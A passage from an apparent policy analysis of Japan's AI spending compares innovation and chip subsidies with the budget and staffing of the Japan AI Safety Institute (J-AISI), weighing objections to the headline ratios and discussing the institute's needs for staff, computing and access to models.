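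| Budget | Innovation (¥ billion) | Safety (¥ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, initial | 178.0 | 0.6 | 300 to 1 |
| Fiscal 2026, request | 159.4 | 3.6 | 44 to 1 |
| Fiscal 2025, supplementary | 414.0 | 24.0 | 17 to 1 |
| Fiscal 2026, initial | 501.6 | 1.1 | 460 to 1 |
| Last two combined | 915.6 | 25.1 | 36 to 1 |

Combining the supplementary budget with the initial budget approved the next month is fairer than using either alone, because the government planned them together and put nearly all the safety money in the supplementary one. Counting only development, without use and skills, gives the 33 to 1 ratio at the start of this section. The supplementary budget alone would make the government look more generous, and the initial budget alone would make it look less so, though both figures are official.

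The categories are loose. In fiscal 2025, the safety items that the Cabinet Office names are a ¥40 million study of AI governance, a ¥50 million survey of online misinformation and ¥150 million for digital literacy. None of them funds testing of AI models. "Innovation" includes ¥820 million for research on transparent and reliable models, and moving that item to safety would cut the ratio from 300:1 to 125:1. "Innovation" also includes ¥10 billion for research on a combat drone, 17 times the total under the safety heading.

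Japanese budget tables often list an item as part of a larger programme and give only the programme's total. The Cabinet Office's table for the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget lists J-AISI's expansion this way, within a ¥34.1 billion programme. The same ¥34.1 billion also appears in the entries for using AI and for developing it, so adding the three entries would give ¥102.3 billion, three times the programme's budget.

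The Cabinet Office leaves out of its totals any programme whose AI share it cannot separate. This makes the totals more reliable than the individual entries, but too low by an unknown amount. The error could be large, because one Digital Agency project on generative AI in the fiscal 2026 request falls within a ¥593 billion programme.

Ministries can request money without naming an amount and settle it later with the Ministry of Finance. METI did this for fiscal 2026 with its request for investment in AI and chip production and research, so the Cabinet Office reported a total of ¥188.9 billion "plus" requests without a figure. "Appropriateness" made up 1.9% of the ¥188.9 billion. METI ended up with ¥1.239 trillion for AI and chips, and adding that to the total would have reduced the share to about 0.25%.

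The request is also a poor guide to actual safety funding. It included ¥2.79 billion for research on transparent and reliable models, but the initial budget provided only about ¥0.8 billion, and the supplementary budget later added more.

### Do the objections change the answer?

There are good reasons not to take the 170 to 1 ratio at face value. Each row below changes one part of the comparison and keeps the rest the same.

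| Change | New ratio |
|---|---|
| Leave out ¥150 billion of shares | 152 to 1 |
| Count only the framework's AI models | 44 to 1, or up to 61 to 1 |
| Count all spending on trustworthy AI, not only J-AISI's | 59 to 1 |
| Give J-AISI ¥21 billion, the British institute's initial funding | 71 to 1 |
| Count only initial budgets and regular funding | between 160 and 5,200 to 1 |

The best reason not to judge J-AISI by the size of the chip budget is that factories cost more than evaluators. An advanced chip factory can cost more than ¥1 trillion. At ¥12 million a person, the same money would employ 83,000 evaluators for a year, more than any safety institute could use. Even if J-AISI had the British institute's initial funding, the framework would still be 71 times larger. A high ratio is therefore normal for a country that subsidises chip factories, and is weak evidence that its safety institute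 is too small.

The objection is weaker for changes over time, because the framework funded factories and chip research throughout. It is also weaker for the comparison with spending on AI models, where the money on both sides goes mainly to researchers and computing.

Much of the framework's money, including the roughly half that has gone to Rapidus, supports chipmaking and has little to do with the AI systems J-AISI focuses on. Excluding chips shrinks the gap by about two-thirds or more.

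The lower ratios also have a problem. J-AISI's workload depends on which AI models people in Japan use and what those models can do, and foreign companies make the most capable ones. If Japan cancelled its robot model, the ratio would improve, but J-AISI would have almost as much to test.

**Other institutes do safety research.** J-AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists 20 projects at its five partners, which pay for them from outside J-AISI's own budget:

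| Partner | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Informatics (NII) | 6 | Safety questions in Japanese; tests of language models |
| National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) | 4 | Checking a model's statements against the web |
| RIKEN | 4 | Fairer decisions; resistance to attacks on AI systems |
| National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) | 3 | Evaluation tools; standards; safety in particular industries |
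| IPA | 3 | Data quality; security trends |

Some of this work is what a safety institute needs, so leaving it out of the comparison makes Japan's safety effort look smaller than it is. NII's dataset has 1,800 questions with reference answers, all written by people, including questions about scams common in Japan. NII sets aside 336 of them for testing and offers the rest for training. In an earlier round, three experienced people judged each answer that 12 AI systems gave to 183 questions, so that NII could check how well automatic scoring agreed with human judgement.

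Other entries in the catalogue are development work. One NICT project, for example, supplies Japanese text for training language models, and NICT had not removed discriminatory language from its largest dataset. The catalogue also lists no budgets, so we cannot use it to correct the comparison precisely.

The government labels ¥14 billion of BRIDGE programme projects in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget as generative AI safety. Counting all of it lowers the ratio from 3,850 to 1 to about 105 to 1. Counting only J-AISI's grant and the ¥1.5 billion for evaluation methods, which leaves out projects such as the medical language models, gives about 780 to 1. Including research outside J-AISI clearly narrows the gap, but by how much depends almost entirely on which projects count as safety.

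For the latest budgets, the 59 to 1 in the table is a reasonable lower limit, because its safety figure includes everything under "making AI trustworthy", even work on misinformation and AI rules in South-East Asia. That figure could still miss safety research that institutes pay for from their general grants. AIST, for instance, has an operating grant of ¥67.4 billion for fiscal 2026, according to METI. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would add about ¥0.7 billion, which would hardly change the ratio.

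**One objection is that one-off money is not a standing budget.** Accounting for this widens the gap, because J-AISI's regular funding comes out of IPA's ¥7.8 billion operating grant. The framework's initial budget is about 160 times the whole grant. If J-AISI gets about ¥240 million of the grant, enough for 20 full-time staff, the ratio is about 5,200 to 1.

The government has moved most of the framework's support into the initial budget but has not done the same for J-AISI. This difference matters more for hiring than whether the overall ratio is 100 or 200.

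**The state may get some of its money back.** So far this makes little difference, because shares are only a tenth of the two latest framework budgets. It matters more for the pledge, where leaving out the ¥4 trillion of financial support lowers the first ratio from 3,800 to about 2,300. But the state could lose everything it invests in Rapidus, so leaving out all the shares could understate the framework's cost.

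Excluding chips and including other safety work leaves ¥816.4 billion for developing AI and ¥25.1 billion for making it trustworthy, a ratio of about 33 to 1. This is the best single measure of the balance in Japan's AI budget, but it is rough, because some development money makes AI safer and some "trust" money has little to do with dangerous AI. The ratio could also be quite different next year if the government does not repeat the ¥8.8 billion.

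### What does J-AISI need for its tasks?

A better test of J-AISI's budget is whether it covers the work the government has assigned the institute. In its April plan, the Cabinet Office asked J-AISI to develop ways to measure AI safety, test AI systems itself, gather and share information, and lead international cooperation.

Each of these includes several large tasks. For instance, J-AISI is to study AI in critical services such as power grids, and share what it learns about AI incidents with the defence ministry and security agencies. Its own tests are to start with language models and extend to agents and physical AI.

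| Need | What J-AISI has | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 20 full-time staff in early 2026; a target of 60 staff by March 2027 | Permanent funding and better pay |
| Computing power | A test environment due in fiscal 2026 | One-off money, or time on public supercomputers |
| Access to models | A cooperation agreement with Anthropic that does not promise testing before release | Agreements with developers, or a law |

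Suppose J-AISI had five people for each of four areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, agents, and robots) and ten engineers to run the test environment. Those 30 technical staff would be a modest team for such broad work, but they would outnumber all of its full-time employees in early 2026. It would need more people for guides, certification and international work. A staff of 60 might just cover everything if half were technical, but few of the officials on loan from ministries would test AI systems.

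Employing enough specialists would cost little compared with the framework's budget. If J-AISI had 100 employees and spent an average of ¥30 million a year on each, well above the ¥12 million assumed earlier, it would spend ¥3 billion a year. That is about 0.25% of the framework's initial budget for fiscal 2026, and much less than the ¥8.8 billion J-AISI has just received. But J-AISI would need the ¥3 billion every year, and the freedom to pay such salaries.

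J-AISI needs little computing hardware of its own to test a company's closed model, because the model runs on the developer's computers. It needs more to test models that anyone can download, or to search inside a model for a backdoor. METI's earlier programme paid ¥116.6 billion for 53 exaflops of AI computing, or about ¥2.2 billion per exaflop. The full price would be higher if companies paid part of the cost, but J-AISI could afford a useful amount with its new funding.

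The institute could also borrow computing time from its partners. NICT has trained prototype models with up to 311 billion parameters, so the public sector already has some of the necessary equipment and experience. Of the three needs, computing is probably the easiest to meet with a one-off grant.

Money helps least with access to models, because J-AISI can't make any company submit one for testing. Even the British institute has no such power. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but they warn that its access depends on the goodwill of AI companies and has been under threat.

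The American institute is a less encouraging example than it was in 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes it as "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader, no longer publishes its research, and faces concerns about its independence. J-AISI could therefore match a foreign institute's headcount and still lack reliable access or the freedom to publish its findings.

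More staff would help indirectly, because developers have more reason to share a model with testers who can find problems they missed. Japan is also a large market, and J-AISI can offer thorough tests in Japanese. These are useful bargaining points, but a company in a hurry to release a model can ignore them.

### Is J-AISI too small, or should it have a different purpose?

The Cabinet Office calls J-AISI's budget and staff "overwhelmingly" smaller than those of its British and American counterparts, and wants a stronger institute so that Japan can lead in making international rules. The LDP also compares J-AISI with the British institute. Neither bases its argument on the size of the chip budget. Comparing J-AISI with other safety institutes is sensible because, unlike chip factories, they do similar work.

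A second view is that safety spending should mainly help people and companies use AI. Saito, an official in the Cabinet Office's AI policy office, made this case to a J-AISI working group in March 2026. In 2024, 55% of Japanese companies used generative AI in their work, compared with 91% in the United States. Private investment in AI that year was $0.93 billion in Japan and $109 billion in the United States. Saito proposed getting people to try AI first, using the resulting data to build AI that others can trust, and then exporting it.

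METI takes a similar approach. In *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, METI official Tsuruoka (2025) presents safety alongside the need to compete. Tsuruoka warns that relying entirely on foreign AI could increase Japan's "digital deficit", the gap between what it pays and earns abroad for digital services, which reached ¥6.7 trillion in 2024. METI's programme for AI developers also includes a contest that offers at least ¥210 million for ways to find and reduce the risks of generative AI. The prize fund is more than half the size of J-AISI's first known grant.

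If safety spending is meant to support adoption, the natural comparison is with spending on AI use. The two latest budgets provide ¥94 billion for using AI and ¥25.1 billion for making it trustworthy, a ratio of less than 4 to 1, so Japan's safety spending does not look small by this measure.

The evidence that safety worries hold back AI adoption is mixed. In a survey that Saito cited, 40.4% of people who did not use generative AI said they had no need for it, and 38.6% did not know how to use it. Only 3.7% gave worries about leaks, security or safety as a reason. Companies may differ, since Saito also cited evidence that Japanese firms worry more about the risks than American and German firms. J-AISI's guides and benchmarks could help these firms, but free training might do more for the general public.

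Adoption is also a poor reason to fund some of J-AISI's most important work. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers wants to know whether it gives wrong answers or leaks data. The company has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Customers will not demand enough testing for such risks, so the government has to pay for it even if it doesn't increase sales.

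The two purposes could share an institute, but separate budgets would help. The government may be moving in the other direction, since the Cabinet Office's fiscal 2027 request gives no separate amount for the safety evaluations in its new programme for industry-specific AI. If the Diet approves the programme in that form, the budget will not show whether spending on evaluating dangerous capabilities has gone up or down.
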